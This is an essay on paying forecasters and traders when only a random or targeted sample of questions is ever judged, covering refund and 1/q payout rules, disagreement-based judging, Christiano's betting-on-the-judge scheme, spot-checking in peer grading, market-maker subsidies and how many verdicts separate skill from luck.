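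Refunds keep the price at p. Buterin used them in a 2014 post for the Ethereum Foundation about futarchy, Hanson's proposal to use prediction markets to choose policies. Traders price the results of adopting a measure in one market and the results of rejecting it in another. Once the decision is made, the operator reverses every trade in the market for the option not taken.

When trades are reversed, resales must be reversed too. Suppose Ann buys a Yes share at 60 cents and sells it to Ben at 70. If the question isn't drawn, Ben gets his 70 cents back and Ann gives up her 10 cents of profit. If she could keep it, the operator would have to cover it, and Ann could profit from predicting price changes regardless of what the panel might think. So traders can't withdraw their winnings before the draw. Hanson's conditional coupons from 2018 cancel such profits automatically, because people trade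 with money that is worthless unless the historians evaluate the paper.

**Paying nothing** when a question isn't judged is harmless in a tournament, where forecasters put up no money and it is just the fixed payment k with k = 0. In a market, traders would lose their stakes. A Yes share is worth qp and a No share q(1 − p), so the pair is worth only q. Readers who know q could still recover the probability. At q = 0.1, for example, a Yes price of 7 cents would imply a probability of 70%. But prices are unlikely to settle there if the operator sells pairs for a dollar, as Hanson's bank does, because nobody would pay a dollar for a pair worth ten cents. An automated market maker that starts each side at 50 cents would have no buyers either, and if it let people sell shares they didn't own, they could collect a dollar for promises worth ten cents. At q = 0.0001, a Yes share would be worth 0.007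 cents, which an exchange that quotes prices in whole cents couldn't display.

In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) show how to fix this rule. A winning share must pay 1/q dollars, which is $10 here. This is the only payout that gives traders the same expected profit as a properly scored decision market for every possible trade. The Yes share is then worth q × p × (1/q), or p. A trader doesn't need to know q to value the share, as long as she trusts that q is above zero and that the payout will be 1/q.

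The repair works on average, but it makes every purchase partly a gamble on whether the question will be judged. A Yes/No pair costs a dollar and returns 1/q dollars with probability q. Suppose a trader with logarithmic utility believes the probability of Yes is 70% and sees a price of 60 cents. Under a refund rule, she would stake a quarter of her wealth. Under the repaired zero-pay rule with q = 0.1, she would stake about 1% if she can only buy. At q = 0.0001, she would stake about a dollar for every $100,000 she owns. The price might still reflect the average belief of such traders, but they would stake very little money on it.

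A trader can avoid the risk of the lottery by selling a Yes/No pair short for every dollar she spends on shares. Wang and Pfeiffer show that this recreates the payoffs of a scored decision market, in which she neither gains nor loses when the question isn't chosen for judging. But then she may owe money after the verdict, and the operator has to make sure she can pay. Alternatively, outside insurers could take on the lottery risk by selling pairs short, so that ordinary traders would only buy.

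**Settling by the average price** is the worst of the three. If the average ends above one half, Yes shares in an unjudged market pay a dollar. Traders who expect this will value a Yes share at qp + (1 − q), and those who expect the average to end below one half will value it at qp. Suppose the panel has only a 20% chance of saying yes, and the organisers judge one question in ten thousand. A Yes share is then worth about $0.9999 to traders who expect a high average and $0.00002 to traders who expect a low one, and in either case their trades push the average to the side they expect.

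The panel's opinion has little effect on the price. A trader who is certain that the panel would say no still loses money by selling at 90 cents if everyone else keeps buying. Judging more questions helps only if the judging rate is very high. With p = 0.2, the wrong answer can sustain itself at any rate below 62.5%, and below 50% either answer can, whatever the panel is likely to say.

In practice, traders might settle on the answer the panel would probably give, since they need something to agree on and this is the obvious candidate. But readers could then learn from the price only which verdict was more likely. The price would end up near a dollar whether the chance of yes was 55% or 95%.

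One reader of Buterin's *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* built a social media app that combines this rule with a right of appeal. The answer the betting favours stands unless someone stakes money to challenge it. Each further challenge requires double the previous stake, and after a set number of challenges the group's moderator decides. If the first challenge requires $1 and the moderator steps in after five, the last challenger has to stake $16. A wrong price therefore lasts only while nobody is willing to start a challenge. But the moderator no longer judges a random sample, so her verdicts are weak evidence of how accurate the unchallenged answers are.

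### Paying for one choice out of many

Experimental economists have faced a similar problem for decades. They want people to make many choices and take each one seriously, but paying for every choice is expensive. It can also distort the results, since someone who has already won $50 may be more willing to gamble in the next task. So the economists often tell participants that they will be paid for only one task, drawn at random at the end.

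Researchers running large experiments often go further and pay only a random few of the participants. *Testing the effectiveness of lottery incentives in online experiments*, by Ahles, Palma and Drichoutis (2024), shows the attraction. In the part of their experiment where every bid for a steak counted, they had to send the steaks to buyers across a wide area by priority shipping, in coolers with dry ice.

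Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2018), in *Incentives in Experiments*, worked out when it is sound to pay for one random task. They need an assumption called monotonicity, which means that if the experimenter replaces the prize for one task with one the participant likes better, and leaves the other tasks alone, she won't like the whole package any less. Such a participant does best to treat each task as if it were the only one. They also found that if an experimenter is willing to assume nothing more about people, paying for one random task is essentially the only method that works.

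For forecasts, this means that an honest report on question 7 gives the forecaster her best available gamble if question 7 is judged and changes nothing if another question is judged instead. This holds even if she isn't neutral about risk, although the scoring rule may still need adjusting to her taste for risk, as with the square-root forecaster above.

Monotonicity can fail when people merge the draw and the task into a single gamble. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered people a hypothetical choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Four fifths took the certain 3,000. But when the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% preferred the 4,000. The second choice is the first with every probability divided by four. If an experimenter offers the first choice but pays with probability one in four, anyone who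 multiplies the probabilities together will treat it as the second choice, and may answer differently than if payment were certain.

Fortunately, most people don't seem to multiply the probabilities of successive stages. Kahneman and Tversky also described a two-stage game. Players have a 75% chance of going home with nothing at the first stage. The rest get either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but players have to choose between these before the game starts. The 3,000 was chosen by 78% of players, who reasoned as if they had already reached the second stage. An organiser who judges only a few questions would like forecasters to reason the same way.

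Later tests with real money mostly agree. Starmer and Sugden (1991) found that participants didn't treat a whole session as one combined gamble. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) gave some people a single task for real money and others the same task as one of several in a random draw, and found no significant difference between their answers. But Brown and Healy (2018), in *Separated Decisions*, found that the random draw did change participants' choices when they saw all their decisions in one list, though it had no detectable effect when each decision appeared on its own screen. A forecasting site might therefore do better to show its questions one at a time.

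These results don't cover judging rates as low as those Buterin has in mind. A laboratory session usually pays for one task drawn from a few or a few dozen, and a participant knows that she will be paid for something. Experiments that pay only some participants are a closer match. *Shall we pay all* points out that if experimenters pay fewer people without raising the stakes, each person's expected stake falls, and it becomes debatable whether the incentive still works. The expected stake falls in the same way that the penalty q(p − r)² shrinks when fewer questions are judged.

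March, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2016), in *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well*, compared the two ways of keeping incentives up. Their internet participants had a tiny, unknown chance of winning large sums. In the laboratory, one group had a moderate chance of large sums and another had a high chance of moderate sums. They favour a few large payments. This gives some support for dividing pay by q, and it runs against Hanson's worry that people place little value on very small chances of very large sums. But participants in an experiment have nothing of their own to lose, and people who like a small chance of a large sum when it is free may still refuse to put down a deposit for it.

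### If traders doubt the draw

Suppose traders expect the organisers to run only half of the promised deliberations, perhaps because money will run short or the judge will lose interest. If the cancellations are unrelated to the likely verdicts, traders under a refund rule replace q with q/2, which halves their expected profits but doesn't change the price at which they stop buying. Under the repaired zero-pay rule, their doubt lowers the price. With an announced q of 0.1, a winning share pays $10, but a trader who believes p = 0.7 and thinks the real rate is 5% will value a Yes share at only 35 cents. A reader who reads the price as the probability of a Yes verdict will think the panel is likely to say no.

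Selective cancellation does more harm, because it distorts prices even with refunds. A foundation might finish every deliberation that is going well for its projects but quietly drop half of those going badly. If each project has a 60% chance of a favourable verdict, then out of 100 projects drawn for judgment, 60 would get a published yes and 20 a published no, so a share in a favourable verdict is worth 75 cents. Traders who suspect this will push the price up to 75 cents, even though they are all forecasting honestly. To prevent this, the organisers have to commit to finishing and publishing every deliberation they start.

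Prices can also mislead if traders find out too early which questions will be judged. If Samantha's predictors knew which 10 of the 100 papers she would review, they could study those and guess the rest. Their forecasts on the ten would be honest and unusually good, so her verdicts would make the other 90 forecasts look more accurate than they were. The organisers can avoid this by drawing the questions after forecasting closes. They can also number the questions publicly beforehand and pick them using numbers they don't control, such as state lottery results, so that nobody has to trust them to draw fairly.

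Outsiders can also check whether the promised number of verdicts appears, but this takes much longer at low judging rates. At a rate of 10%, an honest organiser has less than a 5% chance of judging none of the first 29 questions. At 0.01%, it takes about 30,000 questions for the chance of no verdicts to fall that low. An organiser who never intended to judge anything could run a busy forum for months before anyone had good grounds to complain. A better promise is exactly one verdict in every batch of 10,000 questions. Each question still has the same chance of being judged, so the incentives don't change, and everyone can see at the end of the batch whether the organiser has kept the promise.

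The 1/q correction gives the organiser a reason not to honour it. If 0.01% of questions are judged, a single drawn question could require paying one forecaster $8,400, on top of the cost of the deliberation. Setting the money aside in advance would reassure people, and in a tournament with a fixed number of forecasters the organiser can work out how much is needed. This isn't possible in a market with shares that pay 1/q, because traders can buy any number of shares on the question that happens to be drawn. Wang and Pfeiffer conclude that no finite deposit is certain to cover the organiser's debts in that case. They describe a version in which traders only sell shares to the organiser, who pays for them at once and owes nothing later. The debts then fall on the traders, who might not pay.

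## Should questions be drawn at random, or picked where people disagree?

A random draw uses most of the judges' time on questions that hardly need judging. Suppose a forum has 1,000 comments and enough money for 50 verdicts. About 900 of the comments are obviously fine or obviously spam, and their prices imply 98% certainty about the moderator's verdict. The other 100 are priced at 50 cents. A random draw will use about 45 of the 50 verdicts on the obvious comments.

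If the prices are accurate, a site that uses a price p in place of a verdict can expect a squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a disputed comment and about 0.02 for an obvious one. A verdict removes that error, so fifty verdicts on random comments would reduce the forum's total expected error by about 2.1, while fifty on disputed comments would reduce it by 12.5. Several people have proposed choosing what the judges look at based on disagreement.

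### Betting on what Judy will believe

Christiano's version has no random draw. In his example, Alice tries to convince Judy that a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, and Bob tries to convince her that it wouldn't. Judy could work out whom she believes, but it would take her a long time. So she first asks them to bet $100 at even odds on what she would conclude. If only one of them will take the bet, she can treat the question as settled without working through it herself.

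Other odds tell her more. Suppose Alice and Bob each think they have a two-thirds chance of winning. Alice will pay up to 67 cents for a share that pays $1 if Judy sides with her, and Bob will pay as much for a share in his own victory. Judy can sell one of each for about $1.33 and will owe only $1, whoever wins. If hearing the arguments would cost her $100 worth of time, 300 such pairs will cover it. In general, if Alice and Bob put their own chances of winning at a and b, and Judy's time costs J, she needs to sell

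J / (a + b − 1)

pairs. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.5 that comes to 1,000 pairs, so a small disagreement gets a hearing only if both sides will bet heavily on it.

The stakes start low and rise. At very low stakes the odds mean little, because Alice would risk ten cents to win one cent if it helped her convince Judy. Bluffing gets more expensive as the stakes go up. Eventually, either the two sides' odds meet and Judy adopts them as her probability, or the gap between the odds yields enough money to pay for her time and she hears the arguments, earning the same amount whichever way she decides.

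Alice and Bob pay for any hearing themselves, so they have a reason to avoid one. If each claims a 60% chance of winning, at least one of them is too optimistic. They could do more research, ask an expert, or pay for Judy's opinion on a single key point, and then agree on the odds without a full hearing.

Using the same procedure on parts of the argument saves more. Alice might summarise what a particular study implies about wages, and Bob might reply that the study's analysis is so bad that Judy should ignore it. They bet on which statement Judy would find the more helpful summary. She either accepts the odds and continues with the main argument, or hears them out on the study, which the gap in their odds pays for. That dispute may depend on further claims, and they can bet on those too. Judy has to read each claim as she would have understood it at the start, so Bob can't win by revealing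 later that he meant an ordinary word in a technical sense.

Christiano illustrates this with a dispute over how many trees there are in North America. If Bob exaggerates the total, he must also exaggerate the figure for Canada, the United States or Mexico, then for one side of the Mississippi, and eventually for a particular hill. Alice can bet against him at every step, and a dispute about one hill is easy to settle.

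Christiano then replaces the dollars with "attention points", each worth perhaps a minute of Judy's time. She hands out one point for each minute she is willing to spend on the whole subject, and anyone who runs out can't make further claims. Stakes must be small compared with the pool, or a few unlucky rulings could use up the points of the person who is right. Over N similar bets, wins and losses partly cancel, so luck typically changes the total by about √N times one stake. Christiano therefore suggests keeping each stake to at most about 1/√N of the pool.

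This limit still leaves Judy a lot of leverage. If she allots 600 points, or ten hours, to an argument with 100 claims, each claim can carry a stake of 60 points, for a total of 6,000. Ten hours of her time can then support claims that would take 100 hours to judge one by one, and the ratio grows when claims rest on further claims. Christiano wanted this leverage because he had very intelligent machines in mind as the arguers.

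I worry most about cases where Alice and Bob agree. If both wrongly expect Judy to accept a claim, their odds meet and she never hears about it. The procedure also doesn't produce a random sample of verdicts, so no one can learn from it how often this happens. Their odds may also meet because they are cautious. One reader of the proposal, imagining himself 99% sure of something, said he still wouldn't offer odds of 80 to 1, because if someone were willing to accept them, he would suspect he had made a mistake.

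### Finding the disputed questions

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested combining Christiano's virtual moderation with Buterin's bets. He wanted the moderators to review the comments on which the machine-learning model and the bettors disagree most, or on which the bettors disagree most among themselves. He also kept Buterin's compulsory first bet because it makes the model harder for attackers to mislead. But disagreement can only show up if enough people have seen the comment, so a scam that reaches only three trusting readers will look uncontroversial.

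Buterin suggested making a verdict more likely as more money is bet. The amount bet is easy to measure, but it isn't quite the same as disagreement. In his example, the forum moderated by Doug matches bets at even odds. If people bet 1,000 units on "down" for a comment and nobody bets "up", the betting volume is large but there is no dispute. A reader who tried out the idea reported in the replies to *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* that most bets against spam would go unopposed like this, so the bettors would pay transaction costs and win nothing. An organiser who wants to find disputes could count only the matched money.

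Gooen would let the judge look through the forecasts and challenge the most questionable ones. He thought this might be more efficient than a random draw, but he expected some messy problems, since forecasters would have reason to concentrate on the questions they expected the judge to pick. He also considered judging a larger share of the questions where a better forecast would be more valuable.

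Buterin has also proposed letting anyone flag an answer for judging. The flagger earns a reward if the flag was justified and pays a penalty if it wasn't. With a reward w and a penalty d, flagging is profitable on average when the chance that the answer is wrong exceeds d/(w + d). With a $20 reward and a $5 penalty, people would flag answers they think have more than a 20% chance of being wrong. One person is enough to flag an answer, whereas the betting shows disagreement only when there is money on both sides.

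### What aiming does to the forecasts

Judging some questions more often than others can be harmless. An organiser can judge long papers ten times as often as short ones if forecasters can see each paper's length. The judging rate for any given paper is then fixed and the forecaster can't influence it, so forecasters still do best by reporting honestly. Problems start when the selection depends on something forecasters can't see, or on the forecasts themselves.

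Flags can distort prices in the same way as readers' complaints about journal papers. Suppose people bet on whether a moderator would hide each of 10,000 comments, and each comment has a 50% chance of being one she would hide. After betting closes, readers flag some of the bad ones. As a result, comments she would hide have a 2% chance of being judged, and comments she would keep have a 1% chance. She will judge about 100 of the first kind and 50 of the second. Only bets on these 150 comments pay out, so a share in "hide" is worth 67 cents, although she would hide only half of all the comments.

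When the chance that a question is judged depends on its price, a forecaster can gain a lot by misreporting. Suppose an organiser judges 10% of the questions that end with a price between 0.4 and 0.6, and 1% of the others. A forecaster whose report sets the price believes that yes has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, the quadratic rule pays her 0.79 on average when the question is judged, which happens 1% of the time, so she can expect 0.0079. If she reports 60%, her average payment when the question is judged falls to 0.78, but the chance that it is judged rises to 10%, so she can expect 0.078, almost ten times as much.

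Which way forecasters lie depends on how the organiser pays for unjudged questions. If forecasters get a full dollar for each unjudged question and face a deduction only after a verdict, they will want to keep their questions out of the disputed range. Someone who believes 55% would lose 2.5 cents on average by saying so, but only a quarter of a cent by saying 61%.

In a market, picking questions where people disagree could keep a question looking disputed after somebody has found the answer. Suppose an automated market maker that uses the quadratic rule shows a price of 50 cents, and a trader is 90% sure of a yes verdict. If she moves the price to 90 cents, she can expect to make only 0.16 cents, because the question will then probably not be judged. If she stops at 60 cents, she can expect to make 0.7 cents. The organiser would then be likely to pay for deliberation on a question that she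 could have answered.

Decision markets have the same difficulty, because the sponsor can score only the forecasts about the action it takes. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two fifths. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If she reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. So she lowers the solar forecast to one third but also claims that wind has no chance. The company then invests in solar, and she expects a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

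### Dividing pay by the chance of judgment

The 1/q correction from decision markets also works when the organiser aims deliberation at particular questions, if every question has a known, nonzero chance of being judged and the organiser uses each question's own chance as q. The results for the forecaster who believes 70% are as follows.

| Report | Chance of judgment | Expected pay without the division | Expected pay with it |
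| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1% | 0.0079 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.78 |

She is still more likely to be paid if she says 60%, but each payment is now so much smaller that she gains nothing by saying so. The trader who is 90% sure of a yes verdict would likewise move the price all the way to 90 cents.

Flags don't distort the price either if the organiser applies the same correction to them. In the example with 10,000 comments, suppose the moderator judges 10% of flagged comments and 1% of the rest, and readers flag one in nine of the comments she would hide and none of the others. She then judges 2% of the comments she would hide and 1% of those she would keep, as in the example. If the organiser multiplies gains and losses by 10 on flagged comments and by 100 on unflagged ones, "hide" and "keep" verdicts carry equal total weight, and the price of a share in "hide" returns to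 50 cents. The organiser needs to know the chance he gave each comment of being judged, but not why readers flagged it.

Chen and colleagues compare the sponsor to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each student's exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded than others, students will spend more time on those. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded, and more weight if that chance was low. A judge who picks whatever looks doubtful, as in Gooen's selective version, can't make this correction because nobody knows what chance each question had. She could instead sort the questions into piles and judge a random share of each, say 20%, 5% and 1%.

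The organiser doesn't have to fix these rates before forecasting starts. According to the 2014 paper, a sponsor can see the final predictions before choosing the chances, as long as forecasters believe that every option has some chance of being drawn and that the sponsor will adjust forecasters' pay to match. So the organiser can look at the prices, decide where a verdict would be most useful, publish the rates and then hold the draw.

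The budget sets a lower limit on each question's chance of being judged. Chen and colleagues proved that the sponsor's worst-case loss grows without bound as the smallest chance approaches zero, because payments are divided by that chance. They also calculated the smallest chance a sponsor can afford by dividing the largest possible payment, before this adjustment, by the budget. If forecasts on a question could cost the sponsor up to $1 before the adjustment, and the budget is $200, no question should have less than a 0.5% chance of being judged.

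Tournaments can partly avoid the lottery. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* and its successor assume that forecasters see each other's reports. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) considers people who report simultaneously, without seeing each other's reports. Under certain technical conditions, each person's uncertainty about the other reports can take the place of a random draw, and the selection rule can be deterministic. An organiser might then always judge the most disputed questions, since nobody could be sure in advance which those would be. This won't help a market, because everyone can watch the price.

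### Checking surprising reports more often

Unequal judging rates can also reduce the amount of judging needed to enforce honesty. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) studies courses in which students grade each other's work and a teaching assistant checks some of the grades. A student earns a reward only if the assistant checks the grade she gave and agrees with it. She might skip the reading and report whatever grade is most common.

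In one of their examples, 80% of assignments are good, and students and assistants each recognise an assignment's quality 90% of the time. A student who always writes "good" without reading will agree with the assistant 74% of the time, and reading carefully raises this only to 82%. If every report is equally likely to be checked, the assistant has to check half of all assignments to make reading worthwhile, even when the reward is worth 25 times the effort.

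Their formulas give a rule that requires much less grading, which is to check about 10% of "good" reports and 29% of "poor" ones. A lazy student who always writes "good" then gets few chances to earn the reward, and one who always writes "poor" gets more chances but is usually wrong. With three students per assignment, the assistant grades 18% of assignments instead of 50%. With ten students, the share rises to 23%, because a larger group is more likely to include someone whose report is selected for checking.

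Zarkoob and colleagues looked for the rule that would keep graders honest with the fewest checks. Under the best rule, each student's chance of a check depends only on her own report, regardless of whether other graders disagree with her. The assistant sometimes leaves a student unchecked even after grading the assignment she reviewed. Disagreement could still be a useful guide, since a course might want additional checks to correct wrong grades. The proof also covers only the case of two possible grades.

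### Some at random, the rest where they help most

All this suggests a mixed design that gives every question a modest chance of being judged and disputed questions a larger one. Here are three ways to allocate the forum's 50 verdicts.

| Use of the verdicts | Rate for the 900 obvious comments | Rate for the 100 disputed comments | Pay multiplied by | Expected error removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
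| All at random | 5% | 5% | 20 | 2.1 |
| Half at random, half on disputed comments | 2.5% | 27.5% | 40 if obvious, 3.6 if disputed | 7.3 |
| All on disputed comments | 0% | 50% | 2 if disputed; obvious ones never pay | 12.5 |

On paper, the mixture is a good deal less accurate than full aiming. But the 12.5 depends on the 98% prices being right, and under full aiming nobody would have a reason to keep them right, and there would be no verdicts to test them against.

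Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, collect human labels mainly where a machine-learning model is uncertain and rely on its predictions elsewhere. On data from opinion research, the census and the study of proteins, they needed far fewer labels for the same accuracy than methods that don't adapt to the model's uncertainty. They were estimating overall quantities, such as averages, which calls for less concentration on uncertain cases than correcting individual answers does. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) explains that each case's chance of being sampled should ideally be proportional to the typical size of the model's error. If the market's prices are accurate, that size is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the price. On the forum, this would mean judging about 4% of obvious comments and 14% of disputed ones, so 36 of the 50 verdicts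 would still go to comments that looked obvious.

The same paper warns that aiming can backfire badly where a model is much less accurate than it appears. If the forum judges only 0.1% of its obvious comments, it will get about one verdict on them per batch. Even if many of the 98% prices are wrong, the moderator will probably find no error, and if she finds one, the estimate will count it as a thousand. Mixing in some uniform sampling limits this problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses an adjustable mixture of aimed and uniform sampling. It sets the mixture halfway between the two in an experiment on protein data and tunes it to the data in one on a post-election survey.

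*Mechanical TA 2* (2021) describes peer-grading software that combines random and targeted checks. By default, teaching assistants check a random set of assignments. Instructors can change the rule to target high grades, assistants can add checks where reviewers disagree, and students can appeal.

The closest match among prediction markets is an experiment in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024). Social scientists traded on whether 41 published experiments would give the same result if repeated. The organisers then repeated the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17. A correct share paid one token on the 24 studies picked by price and 8.5 tokens on the two random ones, because each of those had a 2 in 17 chance of being drawn.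 Without the random picks, traders would have had a reason to ignore any study that seemed likely to finish in the middle.

Holzmeister and colleagues chose the studies the traders were most confident about to find out whether high prices meant better studies. They suggest that someone who mainly wants to learn about the studies themselves might instead repeat those with prices near 50%. The random picks and the adjusted payments would work the same way.

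## Will anyone trade carefully when most questions are never judged?

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for reporting what she believes. If she hasn't read a paper and thinks it has a 50% chance of a yes verdict, 50% is an honest report. Whether she reads the paper depends on how much reading it would earn her, and a low judging rate sharply reduces that.

### What research has to earn

Suppose reading the paper would leave her at either 72% or 28%, and beforehand she thinks these equally likely. Under the quadratic rule, her expected score would rise from 0.75 to about 0.80. Call this improvement d, and let the stake be the number of dollars that organisers pay per point of score. Research that costs c is worth doing only if

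q × stake × d > c

With a stake of $100 and d = 0.05, reading the paper earns her $5 if the organisers judge every question and 5 cents if they judge one in a hundred. The same calculation gives the judging rate needed for her earnings to cover a given cost.

| Cost of the research | Judging rate needed, with a $100 stake and d = 0.05 |
| --- | --- |
| $20 (perhaps an hour of a person's time) | Not worth it at any rate |
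| $1 | 20% |
| 10 cents | 2% |
| 1 cent | 0.2% |

At Buterin's rate, with 0.01% of questions judged, research pays for itself only if it costs less than a twentieth of a cent. Dividing payouts by q, the chance that a question is judged, would bring the expected reward back to $5, but traders would receive very large payments very rarely.

Research that helps with many questions at once pays much better. If learning how Samantha treats small samples improves a forecaster's predictions on 10,000 papers by 0.05 each, the forecaster can expect to earn $500 even at a judging rate of 1%. So a low judging rate encourages people to study the judge rather than individual papers.

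### A market maker that pays for information

In a market, a trader who has done the research also needs someone to trade with. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes an event that one person knows something about and everyone else knows they know nothing about. Anyone who offered her a bet should expect to lose, so nobody does, and the price never reflects her knowledge. Most large exchanges use order books, which match buyers' offers with sellers', and *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) identifies thin liquidity as their weakness. A market on one reviewer's opinion of one paper would have very little liquidity.

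Hanson's solution is to have a sponsor pay for an automated market maker that always takes the other side. His logarithmic version sets the price from its own sales. If it has sold s more Yes shares than No shares, a Yes share costs

e^(s/b) / (1 + e^(s/b))

The price starts at 50 cents and rises as people buy. The sponsor chooses b, which determines how much money it takes to move the price. With b = 100, a trader who wants to raise the price from 50 to 60 cents must buy about 41 shares for $22.31. She makes $18.23 if the verdict is yes and loses her $22.31 if it is no. In general, a trader who raises the price from m to r gains b × ln(r/m) if the verdict is yes.

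This formula also gives the sponsor's largest possible loss. In the worst case, traders push the price all the way to the right answer, from 50 cents to $1, which costs the sponsor b × ln 2, or about $69 when b = 100. The cost depends only on the starting and final prices, not on how many people trade (Hanson 2007, *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*). If Ann moves the price from 50 to 70 cents and Ben moves it from 70 to 90, a yes verdict earns Ann $33.65 and Ben $25.13. One trader moving it from 50 to 90 would have earned the same total. By contrast, a tournament that pays everyone by score pays ten times if ten people find the same thing.

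The sponsor can save money on obvious questions by starting the price at her own best guess. If she starts a comment at 98% and that figure is right, her expected loss is at most about $10 with b = 100, because traders have little information to add.

A short derivation, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, shows that b is what the sponsor pays per unit of information, so b should be higher for questions that matter more. With b = 100, research that moves a trader's estimate from 50% to either 72% or 28% earns her about $10 on average. If the organisers judge only 1% of questions and refund all trades on the rest, the same research earns her about ten cents on average.

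The sponsor can fix this by multiplying b by 1/q. Refunds cost her nothing, so she loses money only on judged questions.

| b | Judging rate | Largest loss on a judged question | Largest loss on average | Trader's expected gain from the research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100% | $69 | $69 | $10 |
| 100 | 1% | $69 | $0.69 | $0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | $6,931 | $69 | $10 |

A sponsor with many markets can accept the last row. If she runs 1,000 of them and promises exactly ten verdicts, she will owe at most about $69,000, which is also the most she could lose on 1,000 ordinary markets with b = 100.

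A larger b makes traders put more money at risk. Hanson requires them to deposit whatever they might lose, and with b = 10,000, moving the price from 50 to 60 cents takes a deposit of $2,231. A trader who believes 60% expects to gain only $2.01 from that trade. Traders who dislike risk will also stop early. Suppose a trader with $5,000 and logarithmic utility believes 70% and finds the price at 60 cents. With b = 100, she will push it almost to 70. With b = 10,000, she will stop at about 63, because going further could lose her a large part of her savings if the question is judged.

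When one bet in a hundred settles and the stakes are a hundred times larger to compensate, only rich traders, or traders with many small bets, can ignore the risk. Hanson wrote in 2003 that risk aversion isn't usually considered a big problem in practice, and that organisers could deal with it by paying in lottery tickets, but he was discussing bets that always settle.

### Money that sits idle

A refund returns a trader's money but not the interest she could have earned on it. Suppose her money would earn a fraction i elsewhere between the purchase and the refund. A Yes share at price m costs her i × m in lost interest, and earns her q(p − m) on average, so she should buy only when the price is below

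p / (1 + i/q)

The same reasoning gives the price above which she should buy No. Here are the two limits for a trader who thinks Yes is 70% likely, if the market ties up her money for a month and she could earn 4% a year elsewhere.

| Judging rate | Buys Yes below | Buys No above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.8 cents | 70.1 cents |
| 10% | 67.7 cents | 71.0 cents |
| 1% | 52.5 cents | 77.5 cents |
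| 0.01% | 2 cents | 99 cents |

At the lowest rate, she won't correct any price between 2 and 99 cents. Raising b doesn't help, because it increases her deposit and expected gain in the same proportion. For her return, a one-month market with a 1% judging rate is like an ordinary market that takes 100 months to settle.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) reviews some evidence on how markets with long waits behave. Page and Clemen analysed more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an online exchange. Prices were reasonably accurate near settlement, but for distant events they were too close to 50 cents. An earlier model by Antweiler may explain this. At a price of 20 cents, someone who bets on yes ties up 20 cents and someone who bets on no ties up 80, so a long wait deters more of the people who would push the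 price down. Above 50 cents, it deters more of those who would push the price up.

Maresca then tested this with AI traders, who could put their money into markets that settled in either four days or two years. The longer wait added only 0.72 percentage points of bias, compared with the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen had found. It affected participation much more, with traders putting 75% of their wealth into the short markets and 17% into the long ones. When Maresca paid them interest on their holdings, the share in the long markets rose to 62%, and about 83% of the loss of accuracy disappeared. AI traders may be more patient or sensible than people, so the small bias is not very reassuring, but their large response to interest suggests paying it as a remedy. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, have started to pay interest on open bets.

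Organisers can also keep the trading period short. If they hold the draw as soon as trading closes, traders get their money back immediately on unjudged questions and wait for the deliberation only on the few that are judged. A forum could do this daily, but Hanson's historians couldn't because the plan is to choose the papers 30 years later.

A neater solution is possible if the organisers fix the number of verdicts, for example by promising to judge exactly one question out of each batch of 100. They can then split a dollar into 100 coupons, one for each question, and each coupon pays a dollar if its question is the one judged. This extends Hanson's pair of "evaluated" and "not evaluated" coupons. A trader can bet all 100 coupons at once, since at most one of her bets can lose. One dollar therefore covers bets that would otherwise require $100, and her return is the same as in an ordinary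 market. But this only helps people who trade on most of the batch, because a specialist with an opinion about one paper is left with 99 coupons she doesn't want.

### How many verdicts separate skill from luck?

The remedies so far have been financial: higher stakes, larger subsidies and interest. They can't replace verdicts as a way to find out which traders are good.

Suppose one forecaster's average score is 0.03 higher than another's, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.3. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers need about

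7.84 × (0.3 / 0.03)² ≈ 780

verdicts. At a judging rate of 1%, that means 78,000 questions that both people have answered. At 0.01%, it means 7.8 million. Judging from fewer verdicts is a gamble, although not a hopeless one. The better forecaster will be ahead after 10 verdicts about 62% of the time, and after 100 verdicts about 84% of the time.

Luck makes skill harder to identify when there are more forecasters. If 100 people are all equally good, their average scores over 100 verdicts will still differ by luck, and the top scorer will typically be about 0.053 above the average, nearly twice the real gap in the example.

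*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between two teams that were hard to tell apart in skill. Metaculus had ten professional forecasters compete with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, but if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025 had been 20 points, which was clearly not luck.

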